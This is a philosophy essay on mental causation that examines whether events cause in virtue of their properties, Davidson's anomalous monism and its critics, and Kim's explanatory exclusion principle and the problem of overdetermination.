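# Whether events cause in virtue of their properties: mental and physical explanations of one effect, and the problem of overdetermination

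## What does it mean for an event to cause something in virtue of its properties?

Mental causation occurs when something mental, such as a belief, a pain or a decision, produces an effect. In an everyday example, someone sprains an ankle, feels pain, and because of the pain opens the freezer to look for ice. Much of morality also depends on mental causation. The usual explanation of why a person is responsible for a wink but not a blink is that an intention caused the wink, even though the eyelid may move the same way in both.

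In the seventeenth century, the puzzle about mental causation was about souls. René Descartes held that minds and bodies are different kinds of thing, and in 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how a mind with no extension and no surface could move a body. Most philosophers have since stopped believing in souls and think that whatever thinks and decides is physical, such as a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes how the puzzle then shifted to properties, which are features, such as being loud or being a decision, that one event or thing has and others can share.

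Suppose that Lena decides to switch on the light. Her decision is an event in her brain. Certain neurons fire in a certain pattern, signals run down to the muscles of her forearm, and her finger moves against the switch. If someone asks why her finger moved, a friend will answer that she had decided to switch on the light, and a physiologist will describe the firing pattern. Both answers are true, and both refer to the same event. But that event had many features. It was a decision, and specifically a decision about the light. It was a firing of neurons at a certain rate. It occurred on a Tuesday. Which of these features made the event cause her finger to move?

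### Properties that matter to an effect and properties that do not

When the mind isn't involved, it is often easy to tell which properties matter to an effect. A square paperweight dropped into soft clay leaves a dent. The dent is square because the paperweight is square, and deep because the paperweight is heavy. The paperweight's colour and price have nothing to do with the dent.

A second stock case comes from Fred Dretske, who wanted to show how a thing's meaning could help to explain its effects. A soprano sings words on a high note, and a glass shatters. The sound has a pitch, a volume and a meaning, but Dretske remarked of such sounds that "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect" (1988, quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*). She could have sung nonsense at the same pitch and volume, and the glass would still have broken. The case is uncomfortable because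 Lena's decision also has a content, which is about the light. If the decision moves her finger in the way that the song breaks the glass, then its being about the light contributes no more to the movement than the meaning of the words contributes to the shattering.

Dretske thought this result intolerable. He wrote that if beliefs and desires made no causal difference to behaviour, he could not see why they would be worth having. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* challenges the assumption behind that remark with an example. A man about to cycle to a friend's house posts a letter because his wife calls out and asks him to. His trip helps to make sense of his posting the letter, although on Dretske's own theory it is not among the reasons that caused him to post it. The example is open to dispute, because his wife would not have asked if he had not been setting out, and that looks like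 a causal connection of some sort. Still, it gives some reason to distinguish what a property explains from what it helps to cause.

The paperweight is an object, and the soprano's case is about a sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives an example closer to Lena's, about an ordinary event. Alice sneezes, and Bob catches her cold. The sneeze was a single event that was both a loud noise and an emission of a virus. Since the loud noise was the emission of the virus, it is true, if odd, that the loud noise caused Bob's cold. Yet the loudness had nothing to do with Bob's falling ill. If the same sneeze also wakes a baby in the next room, the loudness matters to the baby's waking and the virus does not.

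This example illustrates two distinctions, the first of which is between an event and its properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "efficacy" for events and "relevance" for properties. An event is causally efficacious if it actually produces an effect. A property of that event is causally relevant if the event had the effect because it had the property. Alice's sneeze was efficacious because it caused the cold, but its loudness was irrelevant to that effect. Some philosophers speak of "causally efficacious properties" where they mean relevant ones, but separate terms are useful for marking the difference.

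The other distinction concerns what a property is relevant to. Loudness can be relevant to a feature of one effect and irrelevant to a feature of another. A full statement of causal relevance therefore has four places: a cause *c*, a property *F* of the cause, an effect *e*, and a property *G* of the effect. It takes the form "*c* caused *e* to be *G* in virtue of *c*'s being *F*". In Lena's case, *c* is the event in her brain, *e* is the movement of her finger, and *G* might be the property of being a pressing of the switch. Everyone grants that *F* can be the firing pattern, but there is a dispute over whether it can be the property of being a decision to switch on the light.

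This doubt revives epiphenomenalism in a new form. The traditional version holds that physical events cause mental events but mental events cause nothing. Someone who holds that Lena's decision is a brain event cannot accept this, since brain events plainly move fingers. But the doctrine can return as a claim about properties, on which mental events have effects and their mental properties are irrelevant to all of them. Lena's decision would then have moved her finger as a neural event and not as a decision. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as", or the problem of quausation. If this newer version is right, the friend who said that Lena's finger moved because she had decided to switch on the light was like someone who says that a loud noise gave Bob his cold, since both name the true cause by a feature that had no bearing on the effect.

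### How one event comes to have two properties

The worry arises only if Lena's case involves two properties rather than one. Whether it does depends on a distinction between tokens and types. A token event is a particular dated happening, such as Lena's decision at 7.14 on a certain evening. A type is a kind of happening that can recur, such as deciding to switch on a light. Token identity is the view that every particular mental event is a particular physical event. Type identity is the much stronger view that every mental property is a physical property, just as being round and being circular are one property under two names.

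Particular events (tokens) are easily confused with kinds of event (types). Donald Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970), the source of much of the modern debate, finds this confusion in Charles Taylor's argument that there is no ground for identifying the mental with the physical unless "a given mental event" is invariably accompanied by some brain process. Davidson replies that a particular, dated event happens only once, so it makes no sense to speak of what invariably accompanies it, and Taylor must have meant kinds of event. Davidson concludes that particular events can be identical even if no law links their kinds.

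Type identity would solve the qua problem. If being a decision to switch on the light were the same property as having neurons that fire in a certain pattern, that one property could not matter under one description and be irrelevant under another. But most people who worry about the qua problem reject type identity, and the reason they give most often comes from Hilary Putnam.

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, argues against identifying pain with a brain state on the grounds that the identity would require too much. There would have to be a physical-chemical state that any organism is in when, and only when, it feels pain. The brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of that state, as must the brain of any creature on another planet that feels pain, and the brain of a creature that cannot feel pain must not be. Putnam's objection is not that we have separate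 concepts of pain and of the brain state. A person can know that the stove is hot without having heard of molecules, even though temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. Putnam thought it much more likely that one mental property goes with different physical states in different creatures, a possibility philosophers call multiple realisation. The physical property by which a creature has a mental property on a given occasion is the realiser of that mental property. In a human being the realiser of pain is some state of human neurons, and in an octopus it is presumably something else.

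From multiple realisation the argument to the distinctness of mental and physical properties runs as follows.

1. If a mental property and a physical property are identical, nothing could have one of them and lack the other.
2. Pain is a single property, and creatures as unlike as a human being and an octopus can both have it.
3. There is no physical property that every possible creature in pain has and that every creature not in pain lacks.
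4. So, for any physical property at all, there could be a creature that had it without pain, or that was in pain without it.
5. So pain is not identical with any physical property.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Putnam defended as probable. He acknowledged that octopus and mammal eyes evolved separately and ended up almost identical in structure, so evolution might conceivably arrive at the same physical basis for pain everywhere. But the identity theorist claims that every psychological state has the same physical basis wherever it occurs, so a single exception would refute the theory, and Putnam expected hunger to be one.

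An identity theorist can reply that pain is the property of being in the human state or the octopus state or any other state that realises pain. Putnam called this ad hoc and gave no further argument against it. Davidson allowed that a physical expression might well apply to exactly the events to which a mental one applies, though it would be "a lengthy and uninstructive alternation". He based his case against reduction on the absence of strict laws connecting the two vocabularies. Whether the reply works depends on whether such a disjunctive property is a genuine property, and the argument from octopuses does not settle that. The identity theorist can instead give up the single property in the second step, so that human pain is one thing and octopus pain another. This looks less attractive if realisers vary within one person. A belief that Lena has held since she was three has presumably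 survived many small changes in her neurons, and her decision to switch on the light this evening need not involve the same pattern of firing as yesterday's.

So the argument makes the distinctness of the properties probable without proving it, and it leads most of those who accept it to non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend wholly on physical ones but are not identical with them. Davidson said that two events could not be alike in all physical respects and differ in some mental respect, which leaves open that two events might be alike mentally and differ physically. On this view, the event in Lena's brain had the property of being a decision to switch on the light (*M*) by way of a firing pattern (*N*). *N* and the rest of the physical facts fix *M*, but an event could have *M* without having *N*.

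### One event or two?

So far we have treated Lena's decision as one event with two properties. Whether that is right depends on what an event is, a question on which the two philosophers who shaped this debate disagreed.

For Davidson, an event is an unrepeatable, dated particular. We can refer to it in many ways, as we can to an object. "The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79" and "the cause of the destruction of Pompeii" refer to the same event. An event is mental if some description in mental vocabulary picks it out, and physical if some description in purely physical vocabulary does. "Lena's decision" and "the firing of such-and-such neurons at 7.14" can therefore name one event.

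Jaegwon Kim, who did more than anyone to press the problem of mental causation on non-reductive physicalists, built events out of properties. An event on his account is an object's having a property at a time, and he wrote it as [*x*, *P*, *t*]. Two principles define the account, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* gives them in this form:

- [*x*, *P*, *t*] exists if and only if the object *x* has the property *P* at the time *t*.
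- [*x*, *P*, *t*] = [*y*, *Q*, *t′*] if and only if *x* = *y*, *P* = *Q* and *t* = *t′*.

The property inside the brackets is the event's constitutive property, and it is the only one of the event's properties that helps settle which event it is. When Sebastian strolls through Bologna at night, strolling is constitutive, but the event's property of taking place in Bologna is not. Lena's having *M* at 7.14 and her having *N* at 7.14 share an object and a time, so by the second principle they are one event only if *M* and *N* are one property. If the argument from multiple realisation is sound, *M* and *N* are two properties, and there were two events. On Kim's account, then, Lena's decision cannot be a neural event if being a decision is a different property from being a neural firing of that kind.

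Each account has its own difficulty. Brutus killed Caesar by stabbing him, but Kim had to count the stabbing and the killing as two events, because being a stabbing and being a killing are different properties. Davidson has to say when two descriptions pick out the same event. He first proposed that events are identical if they have the same causes and effects, which is circular, because causes and effects are themselves events. He later settled for sameness of place and time. Yet a metal ball can grow warmer and rotate during the same minute, and most people would call the warming and the rotation two events, as Davidson had noticed.

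One reason Kim distinguished events so finely was that explaining why Brutus killed Caesar is not the same as explaining why Brutus stabbed him. Davidson replied that this particular stabbing resulted in Caesar's death and so was a killing, whatever may be true of stabbings in general. Jonathan Bennett suggested that "Brutus's killing Caesar" names a fact and "Brutus's killing of Caesar" names an event, so Kim was saying true things about facts and Davidson about events. If Bennett is right, part of Lena's problem does not depend on how many events there were. If *M* and *N* are two properties, then it is one fact that she decided to switch on the light and another that her neurons fired in pattern *N*, and each fact seems to explain why her finger moved.

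The problem has to be stated differently on the two accounts. On Davidson's, the movement of Lena's finger has one cause, and nobody doubts that her decision produced the movement, because the decision is the neural event. His critics ask whether the decision did so in virtue of *M*, in virtue of *N*, or both. On Kim's account, the efficacy of the decision is itself in question. Two events occurred in Lena at 7.14, and the neural one seems enough to move the finger. The decision is not identical with the neural event, so identity can't explain how the decision has effects. The distinction between efficacy and relevance then matters less, because each event has one property at its core, and asking whether that property is relevant comes close to asking whether the event causes anything.

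Changing the account of events moves the difficulty but does not remove it. In *Mental Causation*, which defends the view that mental events are causes in their own right, Bealer (2007) adopts fine-grained events partly because they are easier to work with. He objects that token identity, in accounts like Davidson's, leaves the role of mental properties unexplained. He adds that an explanation of that role in a framework like Kim's could plausibly be reworked for events of Davidson's sort.

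*Content and causation* lists the positions that seem to remain once the physical world supplies a sufficient cause for every physical event. Either mental properties make no difference to what happens in the physical world, or they are physical properties, or each action has two sufficient causes. None of these is attractive, so we should first ask whether we have to choose among them. Davidson denied that causes act in virtue of their properties, and if he was right, the qua problem does not arise. If causes do act in virtue of their properties, do *M* and *N* supply rival explanations of the movement of Lena's finger, so that accepting the physiologist's answer means giving up the friend's? And if both answers can stand, is every human action overdetermined, like a house fire started at the same moment by a dropped match and a bolt of lightning?

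## Does an event need properties to cause what it causes?

In 1993 Davidson gave his fullest denial that causes have their effects in virtue of their properties, while defending anomalous monism, the theory of mind he had published in *Mental Events* in 1970. The theory is a monism because it counts mental events as physical events, and it is anomalous because it allows no strict laws about the mental. Davidson was answering critics who argued that these two claims together leave mental properties with no causal role.

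### Anomalous monism

Davidson started from three principles, all of which he believed:

- **The interaction principle:** at least some mental events cause physical events or are effects of them.
- **The cause–law principle:** where one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair.
- **The anomalism principle:** no strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events.

The interaction principle is the least controversial. If someone sank the *Bismarck*, then perceptions, calculations and decisions helped cause the sinking. Physical events also cause mental ones, as when a ship's approach causes a man to believe that a ship is approaching.

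A strict law has no "other things being equal" clause, because it lists every condition that could prevent the effect. "Striking a match lights it" is not strict, since it holds only if the match is dry, there is oxygen, and so on. Yoo, in *Anomalous Monism*, adds that strict laws must also belong to a theory that covers everything in its domain without appealing to causes outside it, so "All men are mortal" is not a strict law even though it has no exceptions. The only plausible candidate for such a theory is physics, and probably a future physics.

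Psychology is not such a theory. A blow to the head can interrupt any train of thought, and a tired person may believe two things and fail to draw the obvious conclusion. Davidson also thought that no strict law could link the mental to the physical. Suppose we try to define a man's belief that there is life on Mars without using mental terms. We might say that he makes the sound "yes" on hearing the sound "Is there life on Mars?" But this shows what he believes only if he understands English, makes the sound on purpose and is responding to the question's meaning. Each condition we add uses another mental term. Davidson thought that such definitions fail systematically, because we work out what people believe partly by finding them reasonable, and nothing in physics corresponds to that. He admitted that this was not a proof.

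The principles seem to conflict. Lena's decision caused her finger to move, so a strict law covers the two events. If that law connected decisions of that sort with finger movements, it would violate the anomalism principle. Davidson replied that the law need not describe the events as a decision and a finger movement, because laws are linguistic and an event falls under a law only as described in some way. The cause–law principle leaves open which description that is.

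1. Lena's decision caused the movement of her finger.
2. So some strict law covers the decision and the movement.
3. No strict law is stated in terms of decisions or of anything else mental.
4. So the decision has another description, under which it falls under the law.
5. Only physics offers strict laws, so this other description is physical.
6. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so Lena's decision is a physical event.

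Davidson's argument for token identity is unusual because it derives it from the absence of laws correlating the mental with the physical. Taylor had thought that such an identity required these laws. Davidson acknowledged that he had assumed the interaction and cause–law principles without argument. His argument covers events with content, such as beliefs and decisions, but not pains and tickles.

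### The fruit and the gunshot

Davidson's critics could grant all of this and still object. Ted Honderich made the objection in 1982 with the example of green fruit placed on a scale. The pointer moves because the fruit is heavy, not because it is green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Properties and Causal Relevance* explains how Honderich generalised from this example.

1. The weight of the fruit is relevant to the pointer's movement, and its colour is not.
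2. What distinguishes them is that a strict law connects weight with the reading, and no strict law connects greenness with it.
3. So a property of a cause is relevant to an effect only if a strict law connects the two.
4. By the anomalism principle, no mental property figures in a strict law.
5. So no mental property is relevant to any effect.

Davidson's cause–law principle is that events related as cause and effect fall under laws. Honderich in effect revised it by adding that only the properties by which events fall under laws are causally relevant.

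Ernest Sosa's 1984 example has the same form as the case of Alice's sneeze. A loud gunshot kills someone, but the shot would have killed the victim even with a silencer. Sosa thought that on Davidson's theory, an event's being a decision is as irrelevant to the movement of Lena's finger as the shot's loudness is to the death.

In *The myth of non-reductive materialism* (1989), Kim argued that if anomalous monism is true, whether an event is of a mental kind makes no difference to what it causes. He thought this put the existence of mental properties in doubt, because anyone who believes they are real must hold that they bring events into causal relations those events would not otherwise have. If being a decision makes no such contribution, it is hard to say why we should count it as a real property.

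Epiphenomenalism about properties is older than anomalous monism. Raymont (1999), in *An Idle Threat*, finds it in C. D. Broad, who described it in 1925, and in George Santayana, who held a similar view in 1906 and was content with it. By the time Terence Horgan coined the word "quausation" in 1989, most writers on the subject wanted to avoid the view.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson replied in "Thinking Causes" (1993), published in a volume that also contained responses by Kim, Sosa and Brian McLaughlin. He argued that causation is a relation between particular events and holds however anyone describes them. For example, naming the American invasion of Panama "Operation Just Cause" did not change its consequences.

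Unlike causation, explanation depends on how the cause is described. Suppose that a bomb destroys a bridge, and that the explosion is the day's most newsworthy event. Then the day's most newsworthy event caused the bridge to collapse. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out, telling people that the day's most newsworthy event had occurred would not help them understand why the bridge fell.

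Davidson held that phrases such as "in virtue of" and "qua" belong to explanation. Yoo traces this to a difference between "causes" and "because". "Causes" links names of events, and replacing one name with another for the same event never makes a true statement false. With "because", which links whole statements, such a replacement can make a true statement false. Someone who writes that *c* qua *F* causes *e* qua *G* is therefore either giving a disguised explanation or adding nothing to the claim that *c* causes *e*. On this view, once we know that Lena's decision caused her finger to move, there is no further question whether it did so as a decision or as a firing of neurons.

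Davidson held that being describable in physical terms is as irrelevant to what an event causes as being describable in mental terms. "It is events that have the power to change things", he wrote. Nanay (2009), in *The Properties of Singular Causation*, points out that Davidson left this unclear in *Mental Events* and settled it in "Thinking Causes". If the property of being a decision (*M*) is causally irrelevant in Lena's brain, then so is the firing pattern (*N*), and there is no basis for the complaint that *N* deprives *M* of a causal role.

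Davidson may have meant only that the words we use for an event make no difference to what it causes, which nobody disputes. Nanay thinks he made the stronger claim that no property of an event, mental or physical, has any part in its causing what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* suggests why Davidson might not have separated these claims. He belonged to a nominalist tradition that rejects properties as his critics conceived of them, and he preferred to speak of the descriptions that are true of an event. To such a philosopher, asking whether the decision moved Lena's finger by being mental or by being physical is like asking whether it did so because someone described it in English or because someone described it in German.

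That comparison does not seem right. A German sentence can report the same feature of a sneeze as an English one, but "loud" and "full of virus" report different features, and a sneeze can have either without the other. A nominalist may decline to call these features properties, but they still differ, and the difference affects whether someone nearby catches a cold. The Panama example has a similar weakness. "Operation Just Cause" is only a name, but the invasion involved armed soldiers whatever we call it, and without them its consequences would have been different. The point about words is therefore true but does not answer the critics. The claim that properties play no part in causation would answer them if it were true, but the point about words gives no reason to believe it. *A Powerful New Anomalous Monism* describes the same choice for *Mental Events*, between an interpretation that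 leads to epiphenomenalism and one that fails to give a good account of what properties do in causation.

### Why the volume broke the glass

Nanay tests the stronger claim with a variant of the soprano's case, in which Ella sings the words "Shatter, shatter, shatter" at 80 decibels and a glass shatters. Davidson can say that her singing caused this. But a theory on which properties play no role in causation cannot account for the fact that her volume mattered and her words did not. Her singing at 80 decibels and her singing those words are the same event, so if one caused the shattering, so did the other.

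Davidson can reply that the difference belongs to explanation. "The glass broke because the sound was so loud" is a good explanation and "the glass broke because she told it to" is a bad one, although both identify the true cause. This reply has some force, because it gets the glass case right without any special relation between properties and causing. Raymont goes further, arguing that causal relevance was only ever a kind of explanatory relevance, so a property that explains an effect has all the relevance it could have. But something besides our interests must make one explanation good and the other bad. Someone who cared only about poetry would still be wrong to say that the words had broken the glass. If the answer is that loud sounds break glasses whatever their words, then the volume of Ella's singing mattered to what happened and its meaning did not, which is what the critics meant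 by "in virtue of".

The three critics who replied in 1993 all thought that Davidson had missed the point. They agreed with him that mental events cause physical events, and that one event causes another however we describe the two. They asked what role the properties of events play in bringing about such relations, and Kim saw no conflict between asking this and treating causation as a relation between events. Similarly, if Lena is taller than her brother, she is taller however anyone describes the pair, but she is still taller in virtue of their heights.

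McLaughlin located the mistake in Davidson's treatment of the phrase "*c* qua *F* causes *e* qua *G*". It can mean either of the following.

- The fact that *c* is *F* causes the fact that *e* is *G*.
- *c* causes *e*, and it does so in virtue of the fact that *c* is *F*, that *e* is *G*, and that *F* and *G* are suitably related.

Davidson's objection to facts as causes does not apply to the view that events cause in virtue of their properties. On that view, the cause and the effect are still events, and the facts explain why one causes the other. I think McLaughlin is right about this. Lena is taller than her brother in virtue of their heights, but the relation still holds between the two people rather than between facts, and Davidson gave no reason to think causation is different.

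In "Thinking Causes", Davidson also gives a more conciliatory argument, in which he allows talk of efficacious properties. He argues that two events cannot differ mentally without differing physically, and that physical differences affect what events cause. He concludes that mental properties make a difference too, because they "matter to the physical properties", which matter to causal relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* objects that this reverses the dependence, since a mental difference requires a physical one only because the physical difference accounts for it.

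An illustration of epiphenomenalism that Hugh Elliot published in 1912, and that Raymont quotes, shows the problem with Davidson's reasoning. A screen hides a man who is striking an anvil with a hammer, and a lamp throws the shadows of the hammer and anvil onto a wall. An observer hears a blow every time the hammer's shadow falls on the anvil's. As long as the lamp stays in place, the shadow cannot move differently unless the hammer does, and the hammer's movement matters to the sound. By Davidson's reasoning, the shadow's movement would then matter to the sound too, but it does not. A mental property may be much more closely related to its physical basis than a shadow is to a hammer, but then that closer relation would have to make the property relevant, because the dependence Davidson cites is too weak to do so.

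### Particular causes and general laws

The critics' comparison with height assumes that causation, like being taller, holds because of what the related things are like. Whether it does is a question about causation in general. A singular causal claim concerns particular events, such as that Alice's sneeze gave Bob his cold. A general one concerns kinds, such as that inhaling the virus causes colds. Nanay observes that properties have a clear role in general claims, because if *F*s cause *G*s, something the *F*s have in common must account for it. The role of properties in singular claims is less clear, and philosophers disagree about which sort of claim is more basic.

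Suppose that laws are more basic than causal relations between particular events. Then this sneeze caused this cold because the sneeze was of one kind, the cold was of another, and a law connects the two kinds. On this view, every cause must have some property in virtue of which it causes its effect, and the claim that events simply cause what they cause leaves out part of what causation is.

Suppose instead that particular cases of causation come first and general claims summarise them. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1971 that an effect derives from its cause, whether or not any law ensures that similar causes always have similar effects. The sneeze then does not need to belong to a kind to cause the cold. This makes Davidson's reply much more attractive, because "What made this event a cause?" may have no answer beyond a description of what happened. But the critics can still ask the narrower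 question of why Ella's singing shattered the glass rather than just making it ring. Even if no law makes her singing a cause, the answer will include how loudly she sang.

The law-first view does not hand the critics everything either. Nanay takes a sleeping pill and falls asleep. His taking it was the taking of something sleep-inducing, the taking of a certain chemical and the taking of something white. General claims rule out the whiteness, since white pills as such don't put people to sleep. They do not choose between the chemical property and the property of being sleep-inducing, because there are true general claims about both. So even if every causing depends on a generalisation, the event may fall under several, and it takes a further argument to show that only the physical one counts. (Nanay's own solution appeals to particular instances of properties, which he takes to be neither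 mental nor physical until we group them.)

Davidson's position is awkward whether or not laws are what make one event the cause of another. His cause–law principle commits him to a strict law for every causing, but in "Thinking Causes" he denies that events cause in virtue of the properties that laws mention. These claims are consistent if laws merely accompany causings, but then it is hard to see why every causing should come with a strict law. Hutto (1998) makes a related objection in *Davidson's identity crisis*, arguing that the weaker form of Davidson's reply is not enough to support the cause–law principle. Davidson needed that principle for his argument that decisions are physical events. He assumed it in 1970 and tried to justify it only later. If he had justified it by saying that laws are what make one event the cause of another, he would have conceded that the properties in those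 laws matter.

### What the denial costs, and what the critics still have to show

If Davidson is right that events do not cause things in virtue of their properties, the qua problem disappears for every property, including biological and chemical ones, and nobody needs to explain how a mental property can compete with a physical one. It is also only fair to judge his theory by his own account of causation. Fischborn reports that philosophers increasingly consider it inappropriate to charge anomalous monism with making mental properties idle.

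If events do not cause in virtue of their properties, as Davidson holds, he cannot say, as a claim about causation, that the fruit's weight moved the pointer and its colour did not. The view also raises a less obvious problem for his theory of action. In 1963 Davidson asked what makes one of a person's reasons the reason for which he acted. A man who moves his hand may want to swat a fly, to relieve a cramp and to greet a friend. Any of these wants would make sense of the movement, but he may have acted on only one. Davidson answered that the reason he acted on is the one that caused the movement. This works if the reasons correspond to separate events, only one of which was the cause. But suppose that a single event in the man's brain was the onset of both his want to greet his friend and his want to relieve the cramp. If that event caused the movement without the help of its properties,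 causation cannot settle which of the two he acted on. Davidson could say that he acted on both. But a person can want two things that an action would achieve and do it for the sake of one, and I don't see why that should be impossible whenever the two wants began in one event.

For these reasons it seems better to accept that events cause what they do in virtue of some of their properties. But Honderich's argument may still fail. One problem is his standard for relevance. If someone rests a hand on the scale, or the spring has rusted, the fruit's weight will not produce the usual reading, so the law connecting weights with readings is not strict. The same goes for firing patterns, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is extremely doubtful that neuroscience can supply strict laws. If only properties in strict laws matter, then *N* is as irrelevant to the movement of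 Lena's finger as *M*, and the physiologist's explanation fails along with the friend's. Honderich could accept this and say that only the properties of fundamental physics matter. Or he could admit laws that hold other things being equal, but then there is a case for admitting psychological generalisations too, as several of Davidson's defenders argued.

A second problem would remain even if *N* did figure in a strict law. Honderich argues that because an event must have physical properties to cause anything, it causes things only in virtue of those properties. But a necessary condition need not be responsible for the result. Nobody can talk without having been born, yet being born does not explain why someone can talk. McLaughlin made a related point in 1989. Even if Lena's decision moved her finger in virtue of *N*, and could not have moved anything without some such physical property,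 it might also have moved her finger in virtue of *M*, just as Nanay's pill might have put him to sleep both because it was sleep-inducing and because of its chemistry. To exclude *M*, a critic needs the further premise that if a physical property is enough to explain an effect, no other property can also explain it.

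## Why would a mental and a physical explanation of one effect compete?

In the recent debate, the idea that a sufficient physical explanation leaves no room for any other goes back to Malcolm's *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). Malcolm's example is a man who climbs a ladder because he wants to get his hat back after the wind has blown it onto a roof. Malcolm asked what would become of this explanation if scientists had a complete neural theory of bodily movement, consisting of laws of the form "whenever an organism of structure *S* is in neural state *q*, it makes movement *m*". Such a theory would explain every movement of the man's limbs without mentioning wants, beliefs or purposes.

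Malcolm noticed that the two explanations rest on different sorts of general claim. An experiment could refute a neural law, but not the principle behind the purposive explanation, which is that a man who wants his hat back, and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, will climb unless something interferes. If the man could reach a ladder, had no fear of heights, did not worry that someone would take the ladder away, and had nothing else holding him back, yet still did not climb, we would conclude that he did not really want his hat. Malcolm inferred that neural laws could never be the deeper laws on which such principles depend. But he thought a complete neural theory would show that the principles never apply to anyone, and he argued for this as follows.

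1. The theory supplies a sufficient cause for each of the man's movements on the ladder, and his intention is no part of that cause.
2. So he would have moved in exactly the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat.
3. An intention causes a movement only if the movement would not have occurred without it.
4. So his intention did not cause his movements, and "because he wanted his hat" does not explain them.

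Malcolm accepted that an event can have several sufficient causes at once. But the theory covers every movement except those produced by outside forces, so on his reasoning no movement would ever depend on an intention. He concluded that if the theory were true, people would have no intentions, since he could make no sense of intentions that never affect behaviour. He also thought that nobody could consistently assert the theory, because asserting something is an intentional act.

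The second step is the weak one. If the man's intention is his neural state, then without the intention there would have been no such state, and he would have stayed on the ground. Malcolm anticipated this objection and replied that the identity makes no sense. He argued that nobody could discover where in the brain an intention is located, or explain how having an intention and being in a neural state could be one property. The point about properties is serious, but it does not affect token identity. In 1970, Davidson argued that the events are identical without identifying their properties or locating the intention in the brain.

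In a 1969 reply to Malcolm, Alvin Goldman agreed that a cause must be necessary for its effect, except in cases of overdetermination. But he denied that the neural state's sufficiency makes the intention unnecessary. Suppose it is a law that a person is in neural state *q* when, and only when, he intends to climb. Then *q* is enough to move the man's legs, but without the intention he would also have lacked *q*, and would not have climbed. One condition can be sufficient while another is necessary. For example, three straight sides are enough to make a closed figure a triangle, but every triangle must also have three angles.

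Goldman's reply shows that the second step does not follow from the first, but it does not show that the intention contributes anything. In Elliot's picture of the hidden man at the anvil, the sound never occurs without the shadow as long as the lamp stays in place, yet the shadow makes no noise. In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he had not really proved the two explanations incompatible, and he hoped his paper would provoke a convincing defence of the view that both can hold.

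### Kim's principle

In *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993, first published 1989), Kim reopened this dispute and asked more generally whether any event can have two explanations. Suppose one inspector blames a bridge's collapse on corrosion, another blames it on an overloaded lorry, and each claims to have given the whole explanation. We would ask how the corrosion and the lorry were related rather than simply accept both reports, and we would expect the answer to change at least one inspector's claim. Kim's explanatory exclusion principle generalises this reaction: "no event can be given more than one complete and independent explanation" (quoted in McIntyre 2002, *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion*).

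Kim declined to define "complete" and "independent" and relied on examples to fix their meaning. Beakley (2002) reconstructs the definitions from those examples in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*. An explanation is complete if it cites a sufficient cause of the event. On another reading that Beakley considers, a complete explanation lists every factor that contributed. The principle would then be true by definition, because an event can have only one such list, and even a believer in souls could accept it. Two causes are independent if neither depends on the other. One event can depend on another by being its effect, or in the way that the properties of a whole depend on those of its parts.

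Suppose one explanation of an event cites *C* and another cites *C\**. Kim went through the ways *C* and *C\** might be related.

- *C* and *C\** are one event under two descriptions. There is only one cause, so nothing competes.
- *C* is distinct from *C\** but reducible to it, or supervenient on it, which means that there could be no difference in *C* without a difference in *C\**. The explanations are not independent.
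- Neither is sufficient, but each is an indispensable part of a sufficient cause, like a spark and a gas leak. Neither explanation is complete.
- *C* is a part of *C\**, as the crest of a flood is part of the flood. If the crest alone would have broken the dam, the larger explanation contains the smaller and is not independent of it. If the crest alone would not have broken it, the explanation that cites only the crest is incomplete.
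- *C* caused *C\**, which then caused the event, as when ice makes a car skid and the skid takes it into a wall. The second cause depends on the first.
- *C* and *C\** are separate, and each is sufficient, as when lightning and faulty wiring start the same fire.

Only the fire violates the principle, and Kim offered two ways of dealing with it. He suggested that an explanation is misleading if it leaves out either the lightning or the wiring, so only an explanation citing both is complete. Beakley points out that this uses "complete" in the sense that makes the principle trivial. Kim's alternative was to exempt overdetermined events. The principle then allows two complete explanations of one event, but anyone who accepts both must say how they are related, or admit overdetermination if they are unrelated.

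Most of the list does not fit Lena's case. Her decision and the firing pattern cannot be partial causes if the firing pattern was enough to move her finger. They cannot be links in a chain, since the brain event had both *M* and *N* at the same moment. They are not obviously part and whole, though some accounts of how *M* relates to *N* come close to saying they are. Almost nobody wants to say that her movement was like the fire. The remaining options are identity and dependence.

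Kim's treatment of dependence does little to help Lena's friend. For cases like Goldman's, in which a law pairs each state that features in a person's reasons with a physiological state, he held that psychology meets all the conditions for reduction to physiology. He concluded that "in truth there is only one explanation here". On his view, where the reduction fails, the two explanations are independent, and we must reject one. McIntyre objects that Kim's earlier view was less strict. In 1984 Kim held that one domain's dependence on another leaves open whether anyone could use it to explain or reduce anything. McIntyre thinks the earlier view was right, because we explain an event only under some description, and different descriptions of the same dependence can support different explanations.

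### Why an explanation would have to be unique

Kim's main reason for the principle was explanatory realism, his view of what makes explanations correct. On this view, a statement about an event *c* explains a statement about an event *e* because *c* bears some objective relation to *e*, most importantly causation. Kim compared explanation with knowledge. A person with good evidence that it is raining still does not know that it is raining unless it is. Similarly, a causal explanation can be satisfying and still fail, because the event it cites was not a cause. Moore (2016), in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*, gives the example of a small boy who explains the presents under the tree by Santa Claus. The explanation satisfies him and his friends, but it fails because the presents came from somewhere else.

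The argument from realism to the exclusion principle runs as follows.

1. A causal explanation is correct because it tracks a causal relation between events.
2. Overdetermination aside, an event has no more than one sufficient and independent cause at a time.
3. So, overdetermination aside, an event has no more than one complete and independent causal explanation.

Fuhrmann and Mendonça defend Kim's principle in much this way in *Causas excludentes*, combining causal exclusion with the assumption that explanations state facts. They add that a mental property can be relevant to explaining a physical effect without being relevant to causing it.

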